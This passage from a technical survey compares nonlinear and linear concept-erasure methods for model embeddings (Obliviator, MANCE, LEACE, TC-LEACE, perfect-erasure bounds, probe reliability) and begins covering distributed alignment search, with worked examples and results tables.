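Here A is the attribute, X is the original embedding and Y is a task label the user cares about, such as occupation. The weights τ set how strongly the encoder has to preserve the information in each of the last three terms. Without task labels, Obliviator leaves out Y, which Akbari and colleagues call the unsupervised variant.

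It then solves an eigenvalue problem in a kernel space to find functions of E that correlate as strongly as possible with X, Xᵢ and Y while staying uncorrelated with every function of A in the corresponding kernel space. The values of these functions become the input for the next round.

The method alternates between encoder training and an eigenvalue step because HSIC adds up many separate patterns of dependence into one number, so an encoder can lower its loss by sacrificing a weak but useful pattern. The eigenvalue step makes such patterns easier to see before the next encoder trains. Akbari and colleagues think a single round of optimisation would probably reach a poor solution.

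Each round also gives a point on a utility-erasure curve, which plots task accuracy against how well a probe predicts the attribute. Akbari and colleagues report that Obliviator keeps more task accuracy than earlier methods at every level of erasure, and that erasure reduces task accuracy less in more capable language models. The independent runs of Obliviator come from two groups that have competing methods, so these groups may not have tuned Obliviator as carefully as their own methods.

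### An encoder with a decoder that knows the attribute

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, from October 2026, keeps Obliviator's HSIC penalty on the attribute but preserves other information differently. An encoder turns the embedding X into a code E with 512 coordinates. A decoder receives E together with the true value of the attribute A, and has to rebuild X. Training minimises

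(average squared rebuilding error) + λ HSIC(E, A).

Because the decoder gets A separately, the encoder doesn't have to store it. In the four-point example, with A = 1 for women and −1 for men, E = x₁ is an ideal code because it is independent of gender and the decoder can recover the other coordinate as x₂ = A·x₁.

The paper proves that such a code keeps as much as possible. Write U(X | A) for the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. Since the encoder computes E from X, knowing A as well as X adds nothing about E, so

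I(X; E) = I(A; E) + I(X; E | A).

If E is independent of A, the first term is zero. The second equals U(X | A) − U(X | E, A). If the decoder rebuilds X perfectly from E and A, then U(X | E, A) is zero and I(X; E) = U(X | A). No code computed from X and independent of A can hold more information about X. In the example, each gender has two equally likely positions, so U(X | A) is one bit, which is exactly how much x₁ holds.

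The protection against probes comes entirely from the assumption that E and A are independent. Training an eraser is meant to make them independent but is not guaranteed to. The theorem itself shows only that perfect rebuilding avoids unnecessary losses.

The paper's model also assumes that the embedding is a one-to-one function of the attribute and everything else in the input, and that the two are independent. Biographies violate the independence assumption because occupation predicts gender. To test how much this matters, the researchers generated artificial data with three hidden numbers and a four-valued attribute that depended on one of them. As they varied this dependence from none to complete, a probe's accuracy at predicting the attribute from the code stayed near the 25% expected by chance. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the third became gradually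 harder to recover as the dependence grew.

The table shows the paper's approximate results on *Bias in Bios*. Each row compares occupation accuracy at a similar level of gender accuracy. The baseline for gender accuracy is 53.7%. For BERT, the lower figure in each Obliviator range comes from the unsupervised variant, and the higher one from the variant that uses occupation labels.

| Language model | Gender accuracy (%) | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator (%) | Occupation accuracy, encoder-decoder (%) |
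|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 56–61 | 74 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 56–65 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57 | 50–70 | 76 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63 | 66–74 | 81 |

The encoder-decoder does better in every row, even though it does not use occupation labels. It still loses several points of occupation accuracy, which was 80.5% for BERT and 84.8% for DeepSeek on unaltered embeddings. These figures give only mixed support to the claim that Obliviator's erasure does less damage in more capable models. The upper ends of the ranges rise from BERT to DeepSeek, but DeepSeek also has the lowest figure in the table.

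The paper's tests for leakage are relatively thorough. Its main probe is an MLP with five hidden layers, trained from three starting points, and the paper reports the highest accuracy of the three. After erasure on BERT embeddings of biographies, a different MLP, a kernel classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy. On a dataset of tweets, the nearest-neighbour classifier predicted the writer's dialect with 57.3% accuracy, against a baseline of 50.1%. An MLP reached only 52.9%, so testing with that MLP alone would have missed more than half of the leakage. The researchers also trained five versions of each eraser and reported the one with the best overall trade-off, which favours every method somewhat.

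They also tested for dependence without a probe, by computing HSIC on new data and then shuffling the labels 500 times to see how large it would be by chance. They repeated this on 20 separate samples from each of two tweet datasets.

| Embeddings | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered BERT, either dataset | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Erased, labelled for mentions of other users | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
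| Erased, labelled for sentiment | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Each entry is the number of samples in which the test found dependence at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce only about one in 20, so the codes are not independent of dialect. The condition behind the guarantee does not hold exactly, though detecting this takes thousands of examples.

A network can't use the 512-coordinate code in place of its own embedding. It can use the decoder's output, which has the original size, but errors in rebuilding the embedding can make the network's predictions worse. Replacing the last-layer embeddings of Qwen2.5-7B with decoded ones at every word raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts text) from 3.44 to 2,807. Decoding without changing the attribute was just as damaging. A larger code, trained on more positions in the text, brought perplexity down to 10.9.

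For generating text, the paper therefore keeps the original embedding h and adds only the change between two decoded versions, one for the current value a and one for the desired value a′:

h′ = h + β [d(e(h), a′) − d(e(h), a)].

With β = 1, this reduced a classifier's average toxicity score for the generated text from 0.163 to 0.074 and raised perplexity only to 3.81. However, this is steering rather than erasure, because most of h remains, possibly including most of its information about the attribute.

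### MANCE, step by step

MANCE, a method by Avitan and colleagues, changes embeddings directly and keeps their size. It assumes that natural embeddings lie near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For one attribute, Avitan and colleagues estimated the manifold's dimension at 34 to 53, in spaces with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. An edit that moves an embedding off the manifold may damage attributes that nobody checked, so MANCE tries to move each embedding only along the manifold.

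It first trains an MLP with 512 hidden units to predict the attribute. Then, for each embedding x, it goes through these steps:

1. Find the embeddings nearest to x among the original, unedited ones. PCA on these neighbours gives r perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_r in which they vary most, and the extent σ of the variation along each. These directions approximate the manifold near x, in the same way that a flat plane approximates a small patch of a curved surface.
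2. Calculate the gradient of the MLP's output at x, which is the direction in which a small change affects the prediction most. Scale it to length 1, keep only its components along v₁, …, v_r, and multiply each by its σ. Scale the result to length 1 again and call it û.
3. Replace x with x − λ(x·û)û, where λ is as large as possible without moving x by more than a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours. An upper limit of 64 on λ also applies.

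For example, suppose the neighbours of x = (2, 1, 5) vary only in the first two coordinates, three times as much in the first as in the second, and the gradient is (0.48, 0.64, 0.6). Dropping the gradient's third coordinate and weighting its first by 3 gives (1.44, 0.64, 0), so û is about (0.91, 0.41, 0) and x·û is about 2.23. If the neighbours are at an average distance of 1, the step can be at most 0.1 long. Then λ is 0.1/2.23, or about 0.045, and x moves to (1.91, 0.96, 5). The third coordinate stays the same, although changing it would affect the prediction too.

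MANCE does this 60 times for every embedding. In each round it finds new neighbours among the original embeddings, so that earlier edits can't distort its estimate of the manifold. Every eight rounds it trains a new MLP from scratch, because an edit that stops one probe from detecting the attribute may leave information that another probe can use.

Avitan and colleagues also test two versions of MANCE with preparatory stages. MANCE+ first runs LEACE, which removes the differences in means. MANCE++ runs LEACE and then CovMatch, which removes the differences in the two main directions of spread. The slower MANCE loop then works only on what remains.

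The approach is slow. On one dataset of 7,200 training examples, MANCE++ took 475 seconds on a fast graphics processor, compared with 4 for LEACE and 24 for Obliviator. It also has to search for the neighbours of each new input. The flat approximation is less accurate where the manifold bends sharply or has few embeddings on it.

### How the methods compare on 119 tests

Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE and competing methods on 39 text settings: three attributes in each of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They took the embeddings from halfway through each model. They paired each attribute to be erased with a control attribute that erasure should preserve. Gender was paired with profession, the safety of answers with their helpfulness, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with answer preference.

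Leakage is the accuracy of a newly trained MLP minus the majority-class baseline, in percentage points. The table gives average leakage under two limits on how many points of accuracy the control may lose, counting only settings where the method stays within the limit. IGBP is an older method that repeatedly trains a non-linear probe and moves embeddings towards its decision boundary. AmbCE++ is MANCE++ without the restriction to the manifold.

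| Method | Leakage, 1-point limit | Settings within limit | Leakage, 3-point limit | Settings within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 | 18.6 | 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 38 | 13.8 | 39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 37 | 9.4 | 38 |
| LEACE and CovMatch | 9.6 | 30 | 8.9 | 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 39 | 4.0 | 39 |
| AmbCE++ | 5.7 | 20 | 9.8 | 30 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 35 | 2.0 | 39 |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 | 38 | 1.0 | 39 |
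| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 | 0.0 | 37 |

Another summary in the paper contradicts the figures above, listing Obliviator as within the 1-point limit in only 13 settings, with no leakage in any of them. The detailed results support the figures above, not this summary. For example, Obliviator stayed within the limit but left leakage of 15.8 points for gender in Llama 3.2 3B and 24.6 in Mistral 7B. Thirteen is the number of settings in which it reduced leakage to half a point or less.

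The results for each attribute show how much of the information left after LEACE is a difference in spread. They are the MLP's average accuracies in per cent, with a 5-point limit for MANCE++.

| Attribute | Majority baseline | After LEACE | After LEACE and CovMatch | After MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0 | 69.3 | 56.3 | 56.0 |
| Gender | 53.9 | 74.3 | 68.7 | 53.9 |
| Safety | 51.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 51.2 |

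Deleting two directions removes nearly all the remaining leakage for sycophancy; in Mistral 7B, accuracy fell from 92.0% to the baseline of 55.1%. It removes about half of the leakage for safety and only about a quarter for gender, so most of the non-linear information about gender must lie in other directions or in more complicated differences.

The limits also matter most for gender. MANCE++ reduced leakage to half a point or less in 3 of the 13 models under the 1-point limit and in 12 under the 5-point limit, while Obliviator did so in none. Under the 1-point limit, MANCE++ left 21.5 points of leakage in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 4.1 for IGBP, but under the 3-point limit MANCE++ left only 0.8.

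The 80 image settings used celebrity photographs embedded with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Avitan and colleagues erased each of 40 facial attributes twice, once with the five least correlated attributes as controls and once with the five most correlated. With the least correlated controls, MANCE++ stayed within a 3-point limit for all 40 attributes, and average leakage was zero. Obliviator also had zero leakage but stayed within the limit for only 29. With the most correlated controls, MANCE++ stayed within the limit for 34 attributes with an average leakage of 2.6 points, while Obliviator did so for 15 with zero leakage.

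That average includes some complete failures. When the controls included lipstick and heavy make-up, MANCE++ left 37.3 points of leakage for the attribute "male", as much as LEACE. With unrelated controls, it left none. Each setting had only 300 test images, so differences of a few points are unreliable.

Avitan and colleagues attribute the gap between MANCE++ and AmbCE++ to the manifold constraint, but the two methods also differ in how they control step length. MANCE chooses λ for each embedding so that every step stays short, whereas AmbCE++ uses MANCE++'s average λ, 29.31, for every embedding. For example, if the longest permitted step is 0.1 and two embeddings have components of 0.01 and 1 along û, MANCE would use λ = 10 for the first and λ = 0.1 for the second. Using the average, 5.05, for both would move the second embedding by about 5, or 50 times the limit. The poor results of AmbCE++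 could therefore come from long steps as much as from leaving the manifold. A fairer test would limit AmbCE++'s step length in the same way.

The near-zero leakage figures may also be too low. Avitan and colleagues measure leakage only with an MLP with 128 hidden units, which is smaller than the one MANCE trains against, and the tweet experiments above show that a different kind of probe can find more. For methods that work in rounds, they also picked the round with the lowest leakage within the limit, using the same test data on which they report the result. With 2,400 test examples, chance alone moves accuracy by about a point, so choosing the best of up to 60 rounds can make leakage look closer to zero than it is. One-step methods such as LEACE have no rounds to choose from. Choosing the best round can't explain a drop from 18 points to zero, but it could affect the ranking of methods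 that are a point or two apart.

No study directly compares MANCE++ with LEOPARD or the encoder-decoder. *MANCE* tests neither, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* leaves out MANCE. It does test LEOPARD, which falls below the encoder-decoder's trade-off curve for BERT.

### What the methods guarantee

Methods that equalise means, covariances or features in a fixed kernel space are the only ones certain to meet their guarantee after training, and that guarantee holds only on the data used to fit them. Broader guarantees require a measure of dependence to be exactly zero for all possible inputs, which a finite sample can't confirm.

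| Method | Guarantee | Probes it covers | Can the output go back into the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel erasure | No linearly readable information in the chosen kernel space | Linear probes in that space | Only after a further map back to ordinary embeddings |
| Mean and covariance matching | Equal means and covariances | Linear and quadratic probes, or all probes if the classes are Gaussian | Yes |
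| LEACE and CovMatch | Equal means, with two directions of unequal spread removed | Linear probes | Yes |
| LEOPARD | Identical distributions if MMD is zero, and equal means in the cascaded version | All probes if MMD is zero, otherwise linear probes in the cascaded version | Yes |
| Obliviator | Independence if HSIC is zero | All probes if HSIC is zero | Not in general, because the number of coordinates can change |
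| Encoder-decoder | Independence if HSIC is zero, with no unnecessary loss if rebuilding is also perfect | All probes if HSIC is zero | Not the code itself, and the decoder's output can badly disrupt text generation |
| MANCE, MANCE+ and MANCE++ | None | None guaranteed, and tested only with a small MLP | Yes |

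## What limits the removal of an attribute, and what does it cost?

When an eraser damages other attributes, the cause may be geometry or correlation. Geometry here means where the information lies in the embedding and which changes the eraser can make. A better method can avoid loss from geometry, as dividing by length did for the two classes on spheres of different radii. Correlation is a property of the people or texts that the embeddings describe, and no method can avoid the loss it causes. If gender and occupation are correlated, a signal that contains no information about gender can't contain all the information about occupation.

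### At most 70 per cent

In the earlier example of nurses and surgeons, half the people are women, 80% of the women are nurses, and 80% of the men are surgeons. Someone releases a signal S about each person, which must be independent of gender. They may compute S from gender and occupation in any way, including with randomness. A reader then guesses the occupation from S.

The guess depends only on S, so it is independent of gender too. The reader therefore guesses "nurse" for the same share r of the women as of the men. Since 80% of the women are nurses, the guess must be wrong for at least |r − 0.8| of them. For the men, it must be wrong for at least |r − 0.2|. The two groups are equally large, so the overall error rate is at least

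(|r − 0.8| + |r − 0.2|) / 2 ≥ 0.6 / 2 = 0.3.

The inequality holds because 0.2 and 0.8 are 0.6 apart, so the distances from r to each of them add up to at least 0.6. The reader is right at most 70% of the time.

The argument extends to any number of occupations. If the best guess of gender from occupation alone has accuracy g, and the genders are equally common, no signal independent of gender can predict occupation with accuracy above 1.5 − g. In the *Bias in Bios* biographies, where g is about 62%, this limit is about 88%. The limit is approximate because the biographies contain somewhat more men than women.

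### What the signal tells someone who knows the occupation

The reader can reach 70% with any r between 20% and 80%. The balanced choice is r = 50%, which gives these numbers for every 100 people:

| | Signal 1 ("nurse") | Signal 0 ("surgeon") |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 25 | 15 |
| Male nurses | 10 | 0 |
| Female surgeons | 0 | 10 |
| Male surgeons | 15 | 25 |

Half the women and half the men get signal 1, so the signal alone carries no information about gender. But no male nurse gets signal 0, so someone who knows that a person is a nurse and sees signal 0 can be certain that she is a woman. Similarly, a surgeon with signal 1 is certainly a man. Releasing the signal therefore reveals the gender of 30 people in 100 to anyone who knows their occupation, which alone would have supported only 80% confidence.

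Accuracy does not reflect this. For nurses with signal 1, the probability of being a woman falls from 80% to 71%, but "woman" is still the best guess. Someone who knows both the occupation and the signal guesses gender correctly 80% of the time, the same as without the signal.

Every release that reaches 70% reveals someone's gender in this way. If the eraser saw only occupation, assigning signal 1 to more nurses than surgeons would also assign it to more women than men. To hide gender, the signal would have to be independent of occupation, and the reader could guess occupation correctly no more than 50% of the time. To beat that, the eraser has to treat male and female nurses differently, and anyone who knows a person's occupation can use the difference to infer their gender.

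### Hiding gender overall or within each occupation

*Conditional leakage* is He and colleagues' term for information of this kind, which reveals something about gender beyond what the occupation reveals. They prove that whenever the attribute and the task label are correlated, any release that is independent of the attribute but informative about the label must have conditional leakage.

They also prove a linear version, which applies to LEACE. Suppose a linear score, meaning a weighted sum of the coordinates, averages g₁ for nurses and g₀ for surgeons, whatever their gender. It averages 0.8g₁ + 0.2g₀ for women and 0.2g₁ + 0.8g₀ for men, a difference of 0.6(g₁ − g₀). Linear guardedness requires that difference to be zero, so g₁ = g₀, and the score no longer separates the occupations on average. Under linear guardedness, a linear score that separates them must have different averages for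 men and women within at least one occupation.

For example, let the embedding be (w, z), where w is +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and z is +1 for women and −1 for men. Its covariance with gender is c = (0.6, 1). LEACE subtracts z times c, which leaves (w − 0.6z, 0). The first coordinate is now 0.4 for female nurses, 1.6 for male nurses, −1.6 for female surgeons and −0.4 for male surgeons. These are the values from the earlier example with the signs reversed. In that example, LEACE had nothing to remove, but anyone who knew the occupation could determine gender exactly.

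*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes SPLINCE, which uses an oblique projection to remove the covariance with the attribute while exactly preserving the covariance with a chosen task label. In the example, SPLINCE moves each embedding along c, as LEACE does, but onto the line through (1, 0.6), the covariance with occupation. The result is (1.56x, 0.94x), where x = w − 0.6z.

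This is x on a larger scale, so the gap between men and women within each occupation grows along with the gap between occupations. As He and colleagues point out, linear classifiers retrained without a penalty on large weights make identical predictions after either method. SPLINCE should therefore help mainly when the classifier is not retrained, or is retrained with such a penalty.

Their own method, TC-LEACE (for "task-conditional"), instead removes the differences in means within each occupation and leaves the overall difference that occupation produces. Fitting it requires labels for both attributes, but the result is a single map that can be applied to new embeddings without labels.

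| Method | Embedding left | Gender differs on average overall? | Gender differs on average within an occupation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (w, z) | Yes | Yes |
| LEACE | (x, 0) | No | Yes |
| SPLINCE | (1.56x, 0.94x) | No | Yes |
| TC-LEACE | (w, 0.6w) | Yes, through occupation | No |

Conditional leakage can occur without correlation. If gender and occupation were independent binary labels, each equally split, a signal that showed only whether the two labels match would be independent of gender. Anyone who also knew the occupation could still work out gender from that signal.

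### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

In their X-ray study, He and colleagues try to hide the presence of chest tubes, a sign of earlier treatment, in embeddings meant for diagnosing a collapsed lung. The 19,237 images come from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Given this difference of 0.77, the diagnosis alone can predict the tube with an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.77/2, or about 0.886.

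The embeddings in the table come from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. The attacker is the better of a logistic regression and an MLP, and all entries are AUROCs.

| | Unaltered | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, across all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
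| Collapsed lung, MLP probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the attack across all images scores 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, but an attacker still scores 0.771 among images with the same diagnosis. Someone who audited only across all images would miss this and conclude that TC-LEACE leaks more, although the second row shows almost no difference between the two methods. LEACE reduces the linear probe's AUROC for the diagnosis by 0.176, and TC-LEACE by only 0.042. The extra loss under LEACE mostly hides information that an attacker could infer from the diagnosis anyway.

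The theorem guarantees some leakage after LEACE, but the amount may be small. With LEACE fitted on the released embeddings themselves, a logistic regression given the diagnosis scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnostic groups, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 with TC-LEACE. So correlation causes little linear leakage after LEACE here. Most of the 0.771 comes from non-linear information, which neither method removes.

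The celebrity photographs support this reading. He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of facial attributes in four image networks, most of them only weakly correlated. After LEACE, the attribute remained detectable among photographs with the same task label, with an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900. TC-LEACE lowered this AUROC by less than 0.01. TC-LEACE reduced the damage to the task mainly for strongly correlated pairs, and the improvement across all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

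The right target depends on the purpose. A hospital that shares embeddings for diagnosis expects recipients to learn the diagnosis, so hiding what it implies about treatment gains little. An employer who wants a score to reveal nothing about gender, even through occupation, needs full independence and has to accept the loss of accuracy. That loss also depends on how common the attribute is. Only 7% of the X-rays show a tube, so by the argument above, full independence would still allow a diagnostic accuracy of up to about 94%.

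### How much information can survive

The 70% limit concerns one task. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) examines how much information about the whole embedding can survive erasure. It assumes that there are finitely many possible embeddings, that each belongs to only one value of the attribute, and that the eraser's only input is the embedding.

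With X for the embedding, A for the attribute and E for the erased output, perfect erasure limits I(E; X) to U(X | A), the same bound as for the encoder-decoder in the previous section. If the output has to keep at least u bits about X, the smallest possible leakage ε(u) satisfies

max(0, u − U(X | A)) ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(A; X) / U(X).

In the nurse and surgeon example with X = (w, z), the total uncertainty is 1.72 bits. Gender accounts for 1 bit, which leaves 0.72, so keeping one bit about the embedding leaks at least 0.28 bits about gender. The upper limit of 0.58 bits comes from a crude method that releases the full embedding for a random 58% of people and nothing for the rest.

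An eraser can keep all 0.72 bits without leakage only if the groups have the same list of probabilities, though the probabilities may belong to different embeddings. Here, each gender has one embedding with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. The *perfect erasure function* maps each group one-to-one onto a common set of outputs with matching probabilities. It sends female nurses and male surgeons to output 1, and female surgeons and male nurses to output 0.

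This output is independent of gender and reaches the information bound, but it is useless for predicting occupation, because half the people with output 1 are nurses and half are surgeons. It shows only whether a person has the typical occupation for their gender, so anyone who knows the person's occupation can use it to determine their gender with certainty. The bound applies to the total amount of information about the embedding, whether or not that information helps predict occupation. The balanced 70% signal carries only about 0.24 bits about the embedding, yet it is far more useful for this task.

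When the groups' embeddings occur with different probabilities, the eraser has to randomise. Suppose women are split 50–50 between two embeddings and men 75–25. To give both groups a 50–50 output, the eraser can send men's first embedding to output 1 two-thirds of the time and to output 2 otherwise, and always send their second embedding to output 2. Some information is lost because output 2 no longer shows which embedding a man had. The paper chooses such random maps by looking for the joint distribution of inputs and outputs with the least uncertainty. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard, but a fast approximation comes within 0.53 bits of it.

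On artificial three-dimensional data, the method reached the bound without leakage when the groups had matching probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, it still erased the attribute but kept less information. LEACE and INLP left the attribute readable, while FaRM and KRaM hid it but squeezed the embeddings into a small region.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also report less leakage than other methods when erasing gender from GloVe vectors and religion from OpenAI text embeddings of online comments. The guarantee is weaker for these embeddings because they had to estimate the distributions from samples. When all embeddings are equally likely, any random pairing between the groups satisfies the theorem. Such a pairing preserves all the information but scrambles its layout, so a probe might need to memorise the pairing to recover anything.

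### Why a probe is a poor guide to the attribute

An eraser has to find an attribute before removing it, and many erasers use a probe to do so. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can mislead even in ideal conditions, where the attribute has its own coordinates and they separate its two values perfectly.

The linear probe with the largest margin is the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest embeddings. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches this boundary if it trains long enough on separable data. This probe provably also uses the coordinates for the main task if they help to separate the embeddings nearest the boundary, even when this does not improve accuracy.

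For example, let the first coordinate, m, encode occupation and the second, p, encode gender. Most women are at (1, 1) and most men at (−1, −1), with a few women at (−1, 3) and a few men at (1, −3). The second coordinate alone classifies everyone's gender correctly with a margin of 1, but a probe with equal weights on both coordinates has a margin of √2, so training favors it.

INLP then subtracts the component along (1, 1), which changes the first coordinate from m to (m − p)/2. A classifier that used only occupation now depends on gender. It also can't classify most people, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both move to (0, 0). A second round of INLP deletes everything left.

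To test this on trained networks, Kumar and colleagues needed a classifier that did not use the attribute, so they trained one on examples that all had the same value of the attribute. They then froze this "clean" classifier and applied INLP to its embeddings. If INLP removed only the attribute, the classifier's accuracy should not have changed.

Each task involved removing one attribute from the embeddings. The first was to detect contradictions between sentences while removing whether they contain negation words. The second was to detect whether a tweet mentions another user while removing the author's gender, and the third was to classify a tweet's sentiment while removing the author's race. The fourth, an artificial task, was to detect number words while removing sentence length. For each task, the researchers varied how often the label and the attribute agreed, from 50% (no correlation)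 upwards.

On the artificial task, INLP eventually reduced the clean classifier's accuracy to 50% at every level of correlation, and did so faster at higher levels. The contradiction classifier also fell to chance accuracy whenever there was any correlation, and both tweet classifiers fell below 60%. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because on the artificial task with 80% agreement, changing the sentence length when accuracy began to drop shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger shift than before erasure.

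The clean classifiers performed worse after INLP removed the attribute, even though they had not used it. This undermines amnesic probing with INLP, which treats such a drop as evidence that the network used the attribute.

Adversarial training failed differently, reducing the contradiction classifier's reliance on negation without eliminating it and barely helping on the other tasks. Kumar and colleagues measured reliance by comparing the classifier's accuracy with a clean classifier's on examples that go against the correlation between label and attribute. Probe accuracy was uninformative because it levelled off at about the rate at which label and attribute agreed. A probe could reach that accuracy by predicting the attribute from the task label, even if the network had removed the attribute completely.

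### Whether later methods meet the objection

Kumar and colleagues tested only INLP and adversarial training, but they conjecture that any method based on probes will fail in similar ways. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) replace INLP with mean projection or LEACE, because INLP makes random changes to the embeddings. Neither replacement trains a probe, so both avoid this unnecessary damage.

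LEACE doesn't deal with correlation. In the example with (w, z), it changes the first coordinate from w to w − 0.6z. A frozen classifier that used only occupation would then start to depend on gender, so LEACE fails the clean-classifier test too. SPLINCE fails it for the same reason. The problem is the goal itself, because hiding gender overall means changing whatever correlates with it.

Methods that keep training new probes, such as MANCE, address a different part of the objection, because they are less likely to stop while the attribute is still readable. But even after the eraser has removed gender's own coordinates, a new probe can still predict gender from occupation with 80% accuracy. An eraser that continues until the probe does no better than chance must also degrade information about occupation. MANCE's control budgets and Obliviator's trade-off curves show this loss and let the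 user stop earlier, which leaves some of the attribute readable.

A more direct solution is to train each probe on people with the same occupation, so that occupation can't help it. Kumar and colleagues obtain their clean probes this way, INLP does something similar for the biographies, and TC-LEACE builds the idea into its formula. In the (w, z) example, TC-LEACE leaves the first coordinate unchanged, so it passes the clean-classifier test. But it protects only against linear probes and needs enough examples of every combination of label and attribute. In the X-ray study, only about 100 images showed a tube but no collapsed lung, and TC-LEACE had to use them to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions.

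## Can interventions show where an attribute is stored?

Deleting an attribute is an unreliable test of whether the network uses it, as Kumar and colleagues' clean classifiers showed. Activation patching can be more precise, because the researcher can predict how each swap of activations should change the output. A probe can compute an attribute itself, whereas patching requires the network's own later layers to produce the predicted answer. If they do so after a swap at layer 1 but not after a swap at layer 3, the attribute appears to be stored in layer 1, though that conclusion depends heavily on which kinds of swap the researcher allows.

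### Distributed alignment search

The researcher starts with an algorithm that the network might be using. Suppose a network sees four objects and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm compares the first two objects, compares the last two, and checks whether the two results agree. To test whether the network makes the first comparison separately, the researcher picks two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. The researcher then uses the algorithm to work out what the answer for the base would be if its first comparison had the same result as the source's.

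| | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A, A, B, C | Yes | No | No |
| Source: D, E, F, F | No | Yes | No |
| Base with the source's first comparison | No | No | Yes |

Both original answers are "no", so a network fails this test if the swap has no effect or merely copies the source's answer.

Networks rarely keep such a result in a single coordinate. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and others developed, therefore looks for a direction or a small subspace. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, describe its central step as rotating both embeddings, swapping part of them and rotating back. The full procedure is:

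1. Choose a layer and a number k of coordinates for the variable.
2. Run the network on the base and the source, and record both embeddings at that layer.
3. Multiply both embeddings by the same rotation matrix R.
4. Copy the first k rotated coordinates of the source into the base.
5. Undo the rotation, put the result back into the base run, and let the remaining layers compute an answer.
6. Compare this answer with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust R by gradient descent to make the predicted answer more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.

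For example, suppose a network encodes the first comparison in the sum of two coordinates and something else in their difference. A 45° rotation turns the sum and the difference into separate coordinates, apart from a constant factor. If the base is (3, 1) and the source is (0, 2), replacing the base's sum of 4 with the source's sum of 2, while keeping the base's difference of 2, gives (2, 0).

Researchers then score the result on new pairs of inputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the network's top answer after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction.

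DAS can handle some curves, such as a circle of days. The circle lies in a plane, so swapping two rotated coordinates transfers a day's whole position. But a rotation can't isolate the symbols that Csordás and colleagues' small recurrent networks store at different scales, or two variables that a network encodes only through their product. To cover such cases, researchers can replace the rotation R with an *alignment map*, an invertible function φ that may be non-linear. They apply φ to both embeddings, swap k of the resulting coordinates, and apply φ⁻¹.

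### Why unrestricted maps always succeed

Sutter and colleagues proved that this test becomes trivial if φ can be any invertible function. Take any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task. There are then alignment maps, one for each layer, with which every swap gives exactly the answer that the algorithm predicts. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. It is possible to list all the inputs, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and digital images.
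2. No two inputs have the same embedding at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some embedding that would make the remaining layers give that answer, without a tie.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a coordinate of its own, in an order that respects the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
5. The network solves the task correctly on every input.

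Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption holds with probability one for untrained transformers. The third assumption can fail in a language model whose embeddings have too few dimensions for its vocabulary, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

A layer with two coordinates, one for the variable and one spare, illustrates the proof. If we number the inputs and let φ map the embedding of input n to (n, n), each coordinate identifies the input, so it determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.

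If the base is input 17 and the source is input 42, swapping the first coordinate gives (42, 17). No input has this code, so we can still choose which embedding φ⁻¹ maps it to. The code identifies both inputs, so it determines the algorithm's answer after the swap. By the third assumption, some embedding makes the later layers give that answer, and we let φ⁻¹ map (42, 17) to that embedding.

An invertible map must send each code to a different embedding, and there are enough embeddings to do this. Slightly changing an embedding leaves the network's answer the same, so each answer has uncountably many embeddings, while there are only countably many swapped codes. The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer, using the spare coordinates to carry information about earlier swaps forward.

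The resulting map is a lookup table for the algorithm's answers. The network contributes little beyond being able to produce each answer when given a suitable embedding. A rotation is far less flexible, with only 120 adjustable numbers in 16 dimensions, no matter how many inputs there are.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

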